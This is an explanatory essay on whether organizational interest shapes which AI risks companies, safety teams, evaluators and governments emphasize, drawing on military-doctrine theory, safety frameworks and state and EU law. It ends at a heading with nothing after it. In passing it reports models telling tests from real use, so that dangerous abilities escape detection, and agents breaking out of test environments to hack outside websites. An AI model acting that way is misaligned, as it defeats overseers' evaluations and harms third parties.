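# Organizational interest and the AI threat models that companies, safety teams and governments adopt

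## The organizations, and what a threat model is

The companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence systems publish views on what could go wrong with them, as do safety researchers, government institutes and campaign groups. Some worry most about people using AI to make biological weapons, some about AI systems that slip out of human control, and some about everyday failures such as false answers and discrimination. Their views influence laws, budgets and decisions about which models to release, so each group has something to gain or lose. This raises the question of whether a company that says which AI risks matter most is reporting what it found or what suits it.

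Political scientists have long asked the same question about armies and ministries. One answer is the bureaucratic politics account, the theory that officials' positions on policy follow from the interests of the organization they serve. Organizational interest here means what an organization gains or loses in money, staff, autonomy, standing and predictability. Applied to AI, the theory predicts that a company will emphasize dangers it is well placed to manage and say little about those whose remedy would drive away customers. The rival view is that people formed their beliefs about AI first and then built or joined organizations that matched them. Outsiders can't easily tell which is right, partly because the companies run many of the tests on their own models and write the reports that everyone else reads.

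### What a threat model is

A threat model describes who or what could cause a harm, how, and how severe the harm would be. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compares company policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and uses the term for "plausible pathways" from an AI system to a catastrophe. In the European Union's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), Samwald, Bengio and colleagues call the same exercise "risk modelling" because "threat modelling" already has a specific meaning in cybersecurity.

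Much depends on which threat model an organization chooses. Suppose, for example, that a company has built a chatbot that knows a lot of chemistry, can operate other software on its own, and gives confident answers whether or not they are right.

A police chemist might see a chatbot as a weapons aid. On this view, the danger is that a customer who wants to poison people will use the chatbot's answers to do it. The company should therefore train the chatbot to refuse such requests, verify who its customers are, watch for suspicious use, and protect the model's files from theft.

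That does little to help a researcher who thinks the chatbot might pursue goals its makers never intended. This could happen without a malicious customer, and it could start inside the company before the chatbot goes on sale. The researcher will want the company to limit what the chatbot can access, monitor it closely, and study why it behaves as it does. If those measures fall short, the researcher will want the company to delay building the next version.

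A doctor has a patient who stayed at home with chest pains because the chatbot advised rest. Nobody meant any harm, and no AI escaped. The doctor wants accuracy tests, clear warnings, and for the company to pay for the damage its product does.

All three can be right about the same chatbot. But companies have limited staff and legislatures have limited time, so whoever ranks these dangers largely decides the remedy. The remedies also burden different developers. Checking customers is a nuisance for a company that sells access to its model and impossible for one that lets anybody download it. A halt to building new versions affects every frontier developer, while compensation for bad advice costs the most for those with the most users.

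The poisoner is a case of misuse, which is harm that people cause on purpose by using an AI system. A chatbot that pursues its own ends is a case of loss of control, which is harm from AI systems acting against the intentions of those responsible for them. The patient has suffered a deployment harm, which comes from ordinary use of a released product. Deployment harms include bias, false information, dependence and bad advice.

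Others classify AI risks differently. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that grew out of a 2023 summit of governments, sorts them into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It puts unreliable answers under malfunctions, next to loss of control. It also drops bias, privacy and copyright, which the previous year's edition covered, to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI capability. The stated reasons are the high uncertainty about the frontier risks and a wish to complement other assessments, including one by a United Nations panel. None of the writers lists a company that sells AI models as an employer. A short list of dangers is therefore weak evidence of commercial motive, since people without a product to protect write short lists too.

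### What each organization stands to gain or lose

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to closed models, which stay on computers the companies control and which customers reach through an app or a paid connection. These companies lose money when a safety rule delays a release or a scandal drives customers away. But they can refuse a customer, monitor use and withdraw a model, so a rule requiring those controls costs them less than it costs a rival without them.

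Some rival companies publish open-weight models. Anyone can download the parameters of such a model (the numbers, set in training, that determine how it turns inputs into outputs), and the company can then neither withdraw the model nor monitor how it is used. Alibaba and Mistral both release models this way and gain users, free improvements from outside programmers and a good reputation among developers. They could lose all of these benefits if regulators decided that every capable model needs constant supervision.

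Such a company has good reason to talk about marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what already exists, sometimes measured against competitors' models. If a library already holds the dangerous information, one more source changes little. Sellers of closed models can use this argument too, and lawmakers have accepted a version of it. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025), a state law on frontier AI, excludes from its definition of catastrophic risk any information the public can already get in much the same form from a source other than an AI model of the same broad kind. A company therefore can't claim this exclusion just because a competitor's similar model already provides the information.

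Safety teams inside these companies have interests that differ from their employer's. When leadership takes a danger seriously, the team that works on it gets more staff, more computing time and more say over releases. But its members also depend on the company for their salaries and for access to the models they study, and they often hold shares in it. They have a reason to stress danger and a reason not to stress it too much, and it is not obvious which is stronger. Samwald and colleagues evidently thought the reason not to stress danger deserved attention in the EU code. A company can satisfy the code's measure on responsibilities by, among other things, giving the job of monitoring risk to an executive who does not also run research or products. The code also lists incentives and independence that encourage staff toward an "unbiased assessment" as signs of a healthy risk culture.

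Outside evaluators, such as METR and Apollo Research, test models that other organizations have built. They need companies to give them access, and a company may not invite them back after a harsh assessment, though a lenient one may damage their reputation. They also gain when companies and governments want more evaluations. In 2023 METR proposed the idea of company safety policies, which call for the sort of testing that METR does. Self-interest could explain this, but it could be explained equally well by a group of people who thought testing was important and therefore both founded an evaluator and argued for testing. The EU code counts an evaluator as independent only if it has no financial, operational or management dependence on the company and reaches its conclusions free of the company's control. The definition leaves open whether needing permission to see the next model counts as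 dependence.

Government institutes test models too. The best known is probably the UK's AI Security Institute, which also provides part of the secretariat for the *International AI Safety Report*. An institute depends on its budget and on ministers' attention. It gains when the leading dangers are ones the state has special knowledge of, such as weapons and cyberattacks, and it loses if companies stop cooperating or if ministers see it as an obstacle to investment.

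Advocacy groups have no model to sell, but they need donors, members and press coverage, which are easier to get when the danger they campaign on is in the news. They can have a good deal of influence on legislation. An analysis of the California bill by the California Legislature (2025) lists Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project as the bill's source.

These are only motives. Anyone can supply a motive for almost any statement and for its opposite, so a list of stakes is useful only if it yields predictions that could fail.

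### Safety frameworks, system cards and risk reports

A safety framework is a company's published policy on which severe risks it tracks and what it will do when a model reaches set levels. Companies began publishing them in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one, and four more joined later. By December 2025, METR counted twelve companies that had published one.

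Most frameworks use capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards. The company starts from a threat model, works out what an AI model would need to do for the harm to happen, and sets the threshold there. It then tests its models against that threshold. In the OpenAI framework that METR compared, a model reaches the "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it can meaningfully help a novice make a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI commits not to release such a model until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. A higher "Critical" threshold calls for safeguards during development too, whether or not the company plans a release.

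These thresholds can affect companies' decisions. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

Thresholds, tests and promised safeguards all start from the threat model, so a danger that the company leaves out at the beginning gets none of them. Whoever decides which threat models to include therefore has a lot of power, and usually works for the company. At OpenAI, an internal body called the Safety Advisory Group reviews and approves the threat models. The commitments also vary. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight.

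A framework sets out what a company plans to do in general. A system card covers one model. The company publishes it around the time of release to describe the tests it ran, the results, and the safeguards it added. A risk report usually takes a wider view and argues for an overall judgment of how much danger the company's models pose, given their safeguards. System cards and risk reports are both self-reported risk assessments, meaning a company's own published judgment of the danger its models pose. Company staff write them, sometimes with contributions from outside testers. An outside reader can check the reasoning, but would need the company's help to rerun the tests on the model as it was before the company added safeguards.

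### What the law requires

Governments have begun to make these documents compulsory, at least for the biggest developers. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, applies its main duties to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Such a company must publish a safety framework, follow it, and justify any material change within 30 days. With each new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, which can be part of a system card. It must disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, though the law does not require it to use any.

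New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is close to California's law and contains the same framework duty. Violations, including a company's breach of its own framework, carry penalties of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. Developers must also cover the state's costs of running the scheme. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will write the detailed rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

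Illinois went further in July 2026 with a law that requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028 and publish a redacted copy of the audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audits are an outside check, but a limited one. *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) describes them as confirming that companies comply with "their own standards", so a company that had set its thresholds too high could still pass.

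There is a case for letting companies set the thresholds. American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that compulsory transparency is the right place to start with a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. The drawback is that the people with the most at stake decide what counts as dangerous. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) judges that the three state laws already amount to a national standard in practice. Those laws may not last in their current form. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that a draft US Senate bill would override state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models.

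The AI Act is the binding law in Europe, and the code of practice is one way to show compliance with it. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI as signatories, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission has had the power since August 2, 2026 to demand documents, obtain access to models and fine companies up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

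The code prescribes some of a company's threat models. Every signatory whose models fall under the safety chapter must assess four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must also consider a longer list that includes privacy, discrimination and public mental health. The signatory sends a full report on each model to the EU's AI Office, but it has to publish only a summary, and only if this is needed to assess or reduce the risks. European officials will therefore often know more than the public about how a company judged its model's risks.

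Lawmakers choose threat models too. In all three American states, a catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. In that incident, a model must help make a weapon, commit a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evade control. The invented chatbot could pose such a risk by helping someone make a weapon or by evading control, but not by giving bad medical advice to thousands of patients one at a time, however many of them died.

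### Influence, sincerity and truth

People who argue about a company's motives often treat three separate questions as one: whether the company's interests influenced a claim, whether the people making the claim believe it, and whether it is true.

Meta refused to sign the EU code in July 2025. Joel Kaplan, the company's chief global affairs officer, objected that the code contained measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", as ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching* reported. Meta had an obvious interest in objecting, since it would have had to carry out those measures, but Kaplan may well have believed what he said. A lawyer can examine whether the code goes beyond the act by comparing the two texts, without knowing anything about Meta. The companies that signed also had interests, since the European Commission offers signatories a lighter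 administrative burden and more legal certainty.

A self-serving claim can be both sincere and true. For example, a company that sells closed models may warn that nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. The warning hurts a competitor, but it is correct, and the company very likely believes it.

Sincere claims can also be false. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. A team could run its tests carefully, report the results honestly, and still be wrong about the model. California and New York both prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Both exempt statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances, so a company can publish a badly mistaken assessment without breaking the law.

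The three questions need different evidence. Tests of the AI model, incidents, and what outsiders find when they get access help show whether a claim is true. Private documents, and whether people act as though they believe what they say, are what show sincerity, if anything does. Evidence that interests influence claims comes from patterns, such as whether organizations in different positions name different dangers, or whether they change their minds when their stakes change. Even a clear pattern might come from selection, in which people who already hold a view join, stay in or found organizations that share it. A statement against interest, meaning a claim that harms the organization making it, is more informative because self-interest doesn't easily explain it, although the harm is sometimes smaller than it looks.

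A claim influenced by an organization's interests can still be true, but hearing the organization make it is weaker evidence. If a company would have announced a low risk whatever its tests had found, its announcement is no evidence about the risk, and anyone who wants to know the risk has to see the test results.

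## What the theory of military doctrine predicts, and how well it held up

Armies face a problem similar to that of AI companies. Years before a war, officers have to decide which enemy matters most and how they would fight it, and they rarely learn whether they were right until the war comes. They know far more about the subject than the politicians who fund them, and some answers bring them more money and freedom than others. Political scientists have spent more than fifty years asking whether officers therefore choose the answers that benefit them. Their theory has had some successes and some serious failures, and both affect how far it can be applied to AI.

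### Allison and the blockade of Cuba

In October 1962 an American spy plane photographed Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and President Kennedy responded with a naval blockade. Allison (1968), in *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, argued that a government is a collection of large organizations and competing officials who want different things, so the usual practice of explaining such decisions by what the country was trying to achieve leaves too much out.

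Allison asked readers to imagine watching chess on a screen that showed only the moves. At first they would assume that one player was trying to win, as in his rational policy model. After a few games they might suspect that several organizations were each moving their own pieces by routine, as in his organizational process model, or that several players were bargaining over every move, as in his bureaucratic politics model.

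The military often followed routine during the Cuban missile crisis. Kennedy's advisers wanted to know whether the Air Force could destroy the missiles without bombing much else. The Air Force had classed the missiles as "mobile" and insisted on as many as 500 sorties. In the second week, civilian experts found on closer study that moving the missiles and setting them up again took six days, but by then Kennedy had chosen the blockade. He also ordered the Navy to draw its line closer to Cuba to give Khrushchev more time to think. Allison concluded from the time and place of one freighter's boarding that the Navy's ships had stayed where they were, though he admitted that his account was partly speculative.

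The bureaucratic politics model adds individual officials, who bargain for the country's interest as they see it, for their organizations and for themselves. Their jobs affect how they see all three, which is the point of the saying "where you stand depends on where you sit". Allison's example is the dispute over the B-36, a long-range bomber that the Air Force wanted and the Navy did not. Predictably, an admiral called it a bad gamble with national security, while the secretary of the Air Force claimed that it could destroy targets that armies might need years to reach.

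Allison applied the saying more narrowly than many people who quote it. He thought an official's job would reliably predict the official's position on budgets and equipment. For many other predictions, he wrote, an analyst would also need to know the "baggage" the official brought to the job, such as old commitments and personal loyalties.

Morton Halperin, a former Pentagon official, gave a fuller account of what organizations want in *Bureaucratic Politics and Foreign Policy* (1974). Besides budgets and morale, he stressed autonomy and what he called an organization's essence, which is the view its leading group holds of what work the organization should do. Pilots who run an air force will fight harder for aircraft than for missiles, even where missiles would do the job. They may also accept less money if they get more control over it.

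Organizational interest can shape officials' views without making them cynical. *Do Bureaucratic Politics Matter?* (Rhodes 1994) quotes a passage from Allison's later book about people who spend their careers in one organization and become convinced that the country needs the organization to thrive. If that is how it works, officials sincerely believe what they say, so asking them whether they mean it won't show whether interest shaped their views.

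### Posen on why armies prefer to attack

Allison explained decisions made over a few weeks, while Posen, in *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984), studied doctrine, the slower-changing set of principles an armed force adopts about how it will fight. He wanted to explain what determines whether a doctrine is offensive, defensive or deterrent, how innovative it is, and how well it fits the country's political aims.

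The organizational half of Posen's argument starts with uncertainty. Large organizations run on routines, which work only if conditions stay much the same. Armed services can count on this less than most organizations. *Exploring the Politics of Military Doctrine* (Fay 2016) lists the reasons Posen gave in a later essay: politicians may interfere, soldiers serve for mixed motives, realistic practice is rare, and the job is to destroy another organization that is trying to destroy yours. A doctrine makes the uncertainty manageable by giving everyone one kind of war to prepare for.

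The theory therefore predicts that officers will prefer an offensive doctrine. An attacker chooses when and where to fight and can follow a rehearsed plan, while a defender has to react to the attacker's. Attacking usually takes larger forces, which justify larger budgets. Politicians also find it hard to question a complicated offensive plan, so officers keep their autonomy.

The theory also predicts that doctrine will stagnate, because officers rise by mastering the existing way of fighting and a new way devalues what they know. Van Evera (2001), in *Militarism*, adds that soldiers have only one possible employer, so they can't take their skills elsewhere if a reform makes them redundant. In the 1930s Britain's Royal Air Force (RAF) resisted civilian demands to shift resources from bombers to fighters. As late as May 1940, according to Van Evera, the Air Staff tried to shut down production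 of the Spitfires and Hurricanes that won the Battle of Britain a few months later.

The poor fit with political aims follows from the military's desire for autonomy. Officers who want to be left alone don't invite politicians into the planning, and politicians who don't understand the plans can't tell whether they suit the country's foreign policy. Something like this happened in France in 1936, when German troops marched into the Rhineland and ministers found that the French army had no force ready for a limited response.

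In Posen's rival theory, balance of power theory, states watch one another's strength because none can count on another for protection. When a foreign threat grows, politicians start to study military matters and overrule their officers, so doctrine changes faster and fits policy better. When the threat is small, politicians have other things to do and the officers get their way. Organizational theory predicts that officers will resist change whatever the threat, and balance of power theory predicts when they will lose.

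Posen tested both theories on France, Britain and Germany between the world wars. Britain built its air defense system after German rearmament alarmed British ministers, who pushed for fighters although the RAF preferred bombers. In Germany, Hitler backed the officers who wanted fast armored warfare, the Blitzkrieg, against more cautious generals. France is harder for the organizational theory to explain, because the theory predicts that an army will want to attack, and the French army prepared to defend, a choice associated with the fortifications of the Maginot Line. Posen argues that French politicians wanted a defensive strategy that gave Britain time to share the burden of a war. The organizational theory does better at explaining why French methods stagnated, because the politicians mostly left those methods to the army.

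He concluded that balance of power theory was the more useful of the two. Three countries are a small sample, and Germany is an odd case of civilians responding to danger because Hitler was himself the source of the danger. Still, organizational theory remains useful for describing what armies do when nobody powerful is supervising them.

According to Fay, General Colin Powell proposed at the end of the Cold War to shrink the American armed forces by 25 percent without changing their structure or doctrine. Service leaders resisted at first, then agreed in order to avoid deeper changes, and presented a united front to civilian reformers for the next decade. They gave up money to keep control, as Halperin would have expected, although this would have looked like a sacrifice to anyone who considered only the budget.

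### 1914, and threats that suit the service

Jack Snyder made a similar argument about the First World War. As Miller (2005) summarizes it in *Defense Policy and Doctrinal Insulation*, armed services like elaborate offensive plans because civilians who can't follow a plan won't meddle with it. Germany, France and Russia all went to war in 1914 with plans for rapid attack, and all three offensives failed.

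Van Evera argues that soldiers make war more likely through the way they persuade governments to buy armed force, not because they want war. To make the case for a bigger army, officers exaggerate how hostile other countries are, how easy conquest would be and how much a country gains by striking first. Civilians who believe these claims may decide that war is unavoidable. The officers may end up believing them too, which Van Evera calls "blowback" and sees in Germany before 1914. He thinks only imperial Germany and imperial Japan had militarism in its full form, so the theory explains two very large wars and few others.

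His smaller examples are closer to the question about AI because they show military services choosing which threat to worry about. In the late 1950s, Air Force intelligence believed in a larger "missile gap", the supposed Soviet lead in long-range missiles, than Army or Navy intelligence did. A large gap justified the Air Force's budget. Between the wars, Japan's army wanted to confront the Soviet Union to the north, while its navy wanted to advance south and risk war with the United States. Before 1914, the head of the German navy said that a huge fleet would keep Britain out of a European war, but the general who planned that war did not intend to use the fleet.

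In each case a service picked the enemy it was equipped to fight. But Van Evera was collecting illustrations, and he doesn't say how often a service endorsed a threat that didn't benefit it. Without that number, it is hard to know how strong the pattern is.

### What the critics found

Krasner (1972), in *Are Bureaucracies Important?*, reexamined Allison's evidence and found officials whose positions did not follow from the offices they held. In the missile crisis, the secretary of defense, Robert McNamara, first called for a diplomatic response. Two of the most important advisers, Robert Kennedy and Theodore Sorensen, were loyal to the president rather than to any department. In the Vietnam debates of 1966 and 1967, the secretary of defense argued for diplomacy while the secretary of state defended the military's prerogatives.

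Krasner argued that the president chooses department heads, decides who advises him and can dismiss anyone who strays too far from what he wants. He accepted that bureaucracies sometimes get their way when the president isn't paying attention. He also found Allison more convincing on how the government carried out the blockade than on how it chose one.

Declassified records from 61 Cold War crises, in which presidents from Eisenhower to Carter considered using force, support Krasner's argument. If jobs determined views, civilians at the Defense Department would have been consistently more aggressive than diplomats at the State Department. They were more aggressive in 30 percent of the crises and less aggressive in 25 percent, with no real difference in the rest.

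Where the advisers worked did affect what they talked about. In more than 5,000 statements from those crises, the diplomats said more about an adversary's politics and the Defense officials said more about its forces. The diplomats also used words that express uncertainty about 12 percent more often, partly because a foreign leader's resolve is harder to observe than the number of tanks. An organization can apparently influence what its people know without determining what they recommend.

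The theory tends to do less well in crises, though, because the leader is directly involved. Monten and Bennett's *Models of Crisis Decision Making and the 1990–91 Gulf War* (2010) found that bureaucratic politics matters less in a crisis, and that it best explains the behavior of mid-level career officials and the drafting of options. Robert Art, another early critic, had conceded in 1973 that bureaucrats would probably win on "institutional bread and butter issues" when neither the president nor Congress took much interest.

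Rhodes, who quotes Art's concession, looked for an issue of that kind and chose what the US Navy buys. The Navy has rival communities of aviators, surface sailors and submariners, and its chief comes from one of them, so a chief who was an aviator should buy more aircraft. Rhodes took the procurement budgets for fiscal years 1956 to 1988 and used regression, a statistical method for separating several influences, to test whether the share spent on aircraft depended on the chief's background. He allowed for wars and any long-run trend.

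The chief's background made no detectable difference. The only statistically significant result was a slow decline in aircraft's share of the budget. One chief, the surface officer Elmo Zumwalt, claimed in his memoirs that he had corrected an overemphasis on aviation. Aircraft averaged 34.5 percent of the budget under Zumwalt and 35.5 percent under his three predecessors, a gap that chance could easily produce. Rhodes concluded that changing ideas about naval power explained the Navy's choices better than interests did.

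This is probably the most damaging result for the theory, since Rhodes tested it where even its critics expected it to work. But Rhodes measured what the Navy bought, and a chief could have argued hard for his own community and lost. A modest effect also might not show up in only thirty-three budgets and a handful of chiefs. Finally, Rhodes compared factions inside the Navy, so the result doesn't show whether the Navy as a whole favored threats that called for a navy.

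Other critics doubted that anyone could test the theory properly. *Rethinking Allison's Models* (Bendor and Hammond, 1992) found it unclear whether the officials in Allison's bureaucratic politics model were expert calculators or ordinary people with too little time, although the two would behave differently. It also argued that the model was in some ways too complex, and that many of Allison's propositions followed only loosely from his assumptions. Bernstein's *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis* judged that the 1999 edition of Allison's book left some of the original's conceptual problems unresolved.

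The theory's list of interests is short, but almost any decision serves at least one of budgets, autonomy, morale and essence. The service leaders of the 1990s gave up money and kept their doctrine. The theory could also have explained their decision if they had given up their doctrine to keep the money.

Elizabeth Kier disputed the premise that an army's interests lead it to prefer an offensive doctrine. In Miller's summary, she argues that either an offensive or a defensive doctrine can bring an army autonomy, money and prestige, so those interests can't explain the choice. Her explanation of French doctrine between the wars begins with domestic politics. The Right wanted a professional army as protection against the Left, and the Left wanted conscripts as protection against the Right. The Left largely won, and a 1928 law cut military service to one year. French officers believed that soldiers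 with so little training could only defend, so they adopted a defensive doctrine. That belief came from the army's culture, and another army might have drawn a different conclusion from the same law.

Miller tested all three approaches on the US Army, which changed its main fighting doctrine at least a dozen times in the twentieth century. Foreign threats explained a great deal, particularly up to the middle of the Cold War. Later the Army used doctrine to insulate itself from shifts in defense policy, as the organizational theory predicts. Miller found Kier's account of France persuasive but didn't think it applied to the United States, where the parties had never fought over control of the army as they had in France.

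### Predictions for AI

The theory works best on routine choices that no leader is watching closely. Writing the list of dangers for a safety framework is often that sort of choice, at least until a model frightens somebody. Applied to AI, the theory makes several predictions that could turn out to be wrong:

- Organizations favor risks whose remedies leave decisions with them. A company should prefer dangers it can manage with its own tests and safeguards to dangers that call for an outsider's permission. Repeated requests for binding outside control would count against this, unless the company was trying to head off something stricter.
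- Organizations favor risks whose remedies need their products or staff. Sellers of closed models should stress dangers that monitoring can stop, and safety researchers should stress dangers that call for more safety research. Researchers who publicly give up on a danger they had built careers on would be evidence against it.
- Organizations favor risks that their own methods can measure. A danger with a convenient test should get a capability threshold before a more serious danger without one.
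- Organizations in different positions name different risks. If companies that sell closed models and companies that give models away rank the dangers in the same order, position explains little.
- Threat models change when the stakes change, even without new evidence. A company that keeps an expensive position after acquiring a new line of business or a stronger rival would be a counterexample.
- Threat models otherwise change slowly, and outsiders step in when a danger becomes visible. Large revisions that nobody forced would count against this prediction. So would a public disaster that left governments unmoved.

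The same predictions apply to government agencies, which have territory of their own to guard.

The rival explanations make different predictions. If selection explains which threat models organizations adopt, founders and staff should have held their views before they could gain from them, keep them when those views hurt their interests, and leave if their employer drops them. If evidence explains it, organizations should change their threat models together after the same test result or accident, including the organizations that lose by the change. If specialization explains it, as the Cold War records suggest, biologists will talk about biology and security engineers about theft, but their recommendations won't match their employers' interests. Kier's argument implies that two companies with the same business and different histories will adopt different threat models. Krasner's implies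 that a company's threat models depend on its chief executive and may change when a new one arrives.

An organization's threat model at a single point in time will rarely show whether interest or belief explains it. Someone who believes in close monitoring might well found a company that sells closed models and also worry most about dangers that monitoring can stop, so both explanations predict the same list of risks. Evidence over time is more useful, because an organization's circumstances can change in ways that make a belief less convenient without giving anyone a reason to doubt it.

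An organization can also start with a belief and later move away from it. In *Ideas, Bureaucratic Politics, and the Crafting of Foreign Policy*, Drezner studied "missionary" institutions, which governments set up around an idea, and pointed out that bureaucratic politics makes their survival far from certain. A company founded on worry about AI might keep its founders' views for years, then adjust them to stay in business. Selection would explain the threat models it adopted before that change, while organizational interest would explain the later ones.

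### Where the comparison with armies breaks down

Armies and AI companies differ most in the source of the danger. An army's threats come from an enemy, so exaggerating them brings in money. An AI company's threat models describe harm from its own product, and a frightening assessment may impress investors with the model's power, or it may drive away customers and attract regulators. The theory is therefore a better guide to which dangers a company will name than to how severe it will say they are.

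An army serves one government, which can't easily get its defense elsewhere. AI companies have many customers, who can leave over faults they notice, such as false answers, but can't easily tell whether a model might help someone make a weapon. A rival company with its own experts can challenge an inflated claim, much as Army and Navy intelligence disagreed with the Air Force about missiles. But competition can also hurt a company that delays a release when its rivals don't, and a peacetime army faces no close equivalent to that pressure.

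Companies have owners too, and usually a chief executive with more power over subordinates than a president has over the Pentagon. The chief executive can appoint the head of a safety team, cut its budget or dissolve it. This makes Krasner's objection stronger for companies than it was for the US government. A safety team's interest in growing may matter little if the chief executive has other plans for it.

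AI researchers also depend less on their employer than military officers do. Van Evera expects people with only one possible employer to defend it hardest, and a good AI researcher can find another job quickly. Researchers should therefore be less inclined to defend their company, although owning shares in it gives them a reason to.

Finally, governments have less control over AI companies than over their militaries. The ministers who overruled the RAF already paid for it and could replace its leaders. A government can't normally appoint a company's managers, and it gets much of its information about new models from the company. Posen's politicians often had help from dissenting officers who knew what was technically possible. Employees who speak out and independent evaluators could help governments in the same way, but a government that waits for a visible accident may have to act before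 it has found such people.

Ignoring experts because they have an interest in the answer would also be a mistake. *Leaders, Bureaucracy, and Miscalculation in International Crisis* reports that, from 1946 to 2015, governments that brought bureaucrats into the leader's decisions tended to do better in crises.

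## The view that self-interest shapes which AI risks companies name

Critics who think commercial interest shapes AI companies' warnings disagree about how. Some think companies talk up danger because alarm is good for business. Others think companies play it down because candor delays products and gives plaintiffs evidence. In October 2026, people from both camps attacked the same draft law, which an AI company had written.

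### Why alarm might pay

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, warned that the most advanced models were dangerous and needed regulation and independent testing before release. Their companies were also preparing to sell shares to the public for the first time. The Associated Press suggested in *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) that they stood to gain political influence before the midterm elections and money from the share sales.

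A company's warning about its model's dangers can also advertise the model's abilities. An investor may reason that a model clever enough to help someone make a biological weapon can probably do a good deal of paid work. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow, had just had two profitable quarters in a row, and was boasting of a possible market of $30 trillion. Doescher (2026), in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top*, argued that Anthropic can't let many more competitors in unless its revenue keeps growing at an extraordinary rate.

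These facts establish a motive, but showing that companies benefit financially from raising alarm would take evidence about investors, such as a higher valuation after a warning than before it. The political drawbacks are easier to see. President Trump dismissed talk of risks to humanity as a "HOAX" designed to help China, and *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reported that by late October AI leaders were becoming a serious political liability in Washington.

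Anthropic replied to the Associated Press that it has asked for regulation for several years. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says the company did so even when critics accused it of hype or "doomerism", and he links to his July 2023 Senate testimony. This is a good answer to the claim that the share sale explains the warnings, but a weaker answer to the claim that the business model explains them, because Anthropic was already selling access to a closed model in 2023.

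Sarah Shoker used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team and is now a fellow at a security research lab at the University of California, Berkeley. She told the Associated Press that talk of existential risk, meaning human extinction or something close to it, crowds out dangers that already exist. Her example was military AI, which she said is "already used to kill people". She also thinks AI companies are more comfortable when the conversation turns away from mass surveillance, the environmental effects of data centers and uncontrolled hacking incidents. A company might prefer to discuss the distant danger because nobody can sue over a catastrophe that hasn't happened and the whole industry shares the blame for it, whereas investigators can trace a hacked website to one company's agent.

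Shoker's argument assumes that attention is scarce. The same news story also described agents that had broken out of company test environments and hacked outside websites, so at least some of the press covered both. Her argument is probably stronger for legislatures, which may pass one AI law in a session and then turn to other issues.

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (April 2025), Khlaaf and Myers West, researchers at the AI Now Institute, a critic of the industry, argued that alarm about AI not only distracts people but also lets companies decide how much danger everyone else should accept. They compared AI with nuclear power. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project, distinguished between estimating a risk, which experts do, and deciding how much risk to tolerate, which society does through its elected representatives and regulators. He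 suggested an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk that people accept in ordinary life. With a limit like that, an engineer can show that a reactor is too dangerous even if its builder disagrees.

No government had agreed on a limit for AI, so companies and safety groups set their own. According to Khlaaf and Myers West, they justified looser standards by pointing to an arms race with China and to speculative catastrophes. On this account, an unreliable model in a weapons system starts to look acceptable if the worst outcome is China winning that race. Khlaaf and Myers West call this "safety revisionism", because companies keep engineers' terms such as "safety case" while weakening what they mean.

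Starr also distinguished between the chance of a single event that kills many people and a person's yearly chance of dying. He thought democracies weigh both, while autocracies and armed forces give too much weight to the first. The American state laws on catastrophic AI risk cover only single incidents, so they address only the first kind of risk.

The paper is mostly about military AI, where its case is strongest. Elsewhere it shows that AI developers use safety terms more loosely than engineers do. Academics with no product to sell also use them loosely, so it is less clear that self-interest is the reason. Since the paper was published, legislatures in three states have written damage and casualty figures into law, but companies still set the thresholds that trigger their own safeguards.

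In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes how concern about safety can help a company recruit. He says many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell this to the companies they turned down. By his account, those companies then become more interested in the practice, and customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and thinks it makes the whole industry safer. It may, but a reputation for caution also gives Anthropic a commercial advantage by attracting talented staff.

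Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who is more pessimistic about AI than Amodei, thinks Amodei's optimism is convenient too. He wrote in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Amodei "has to take this position" that competent, careful work can make the risks acceptable, because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy of building the technology to make it safer. If Mowshowitz is right, the most useful threat model for an AI company is one in which the danger is serious enough to require experts but still manageable by them.

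### Amodei's plan and the charge of regulatory capture

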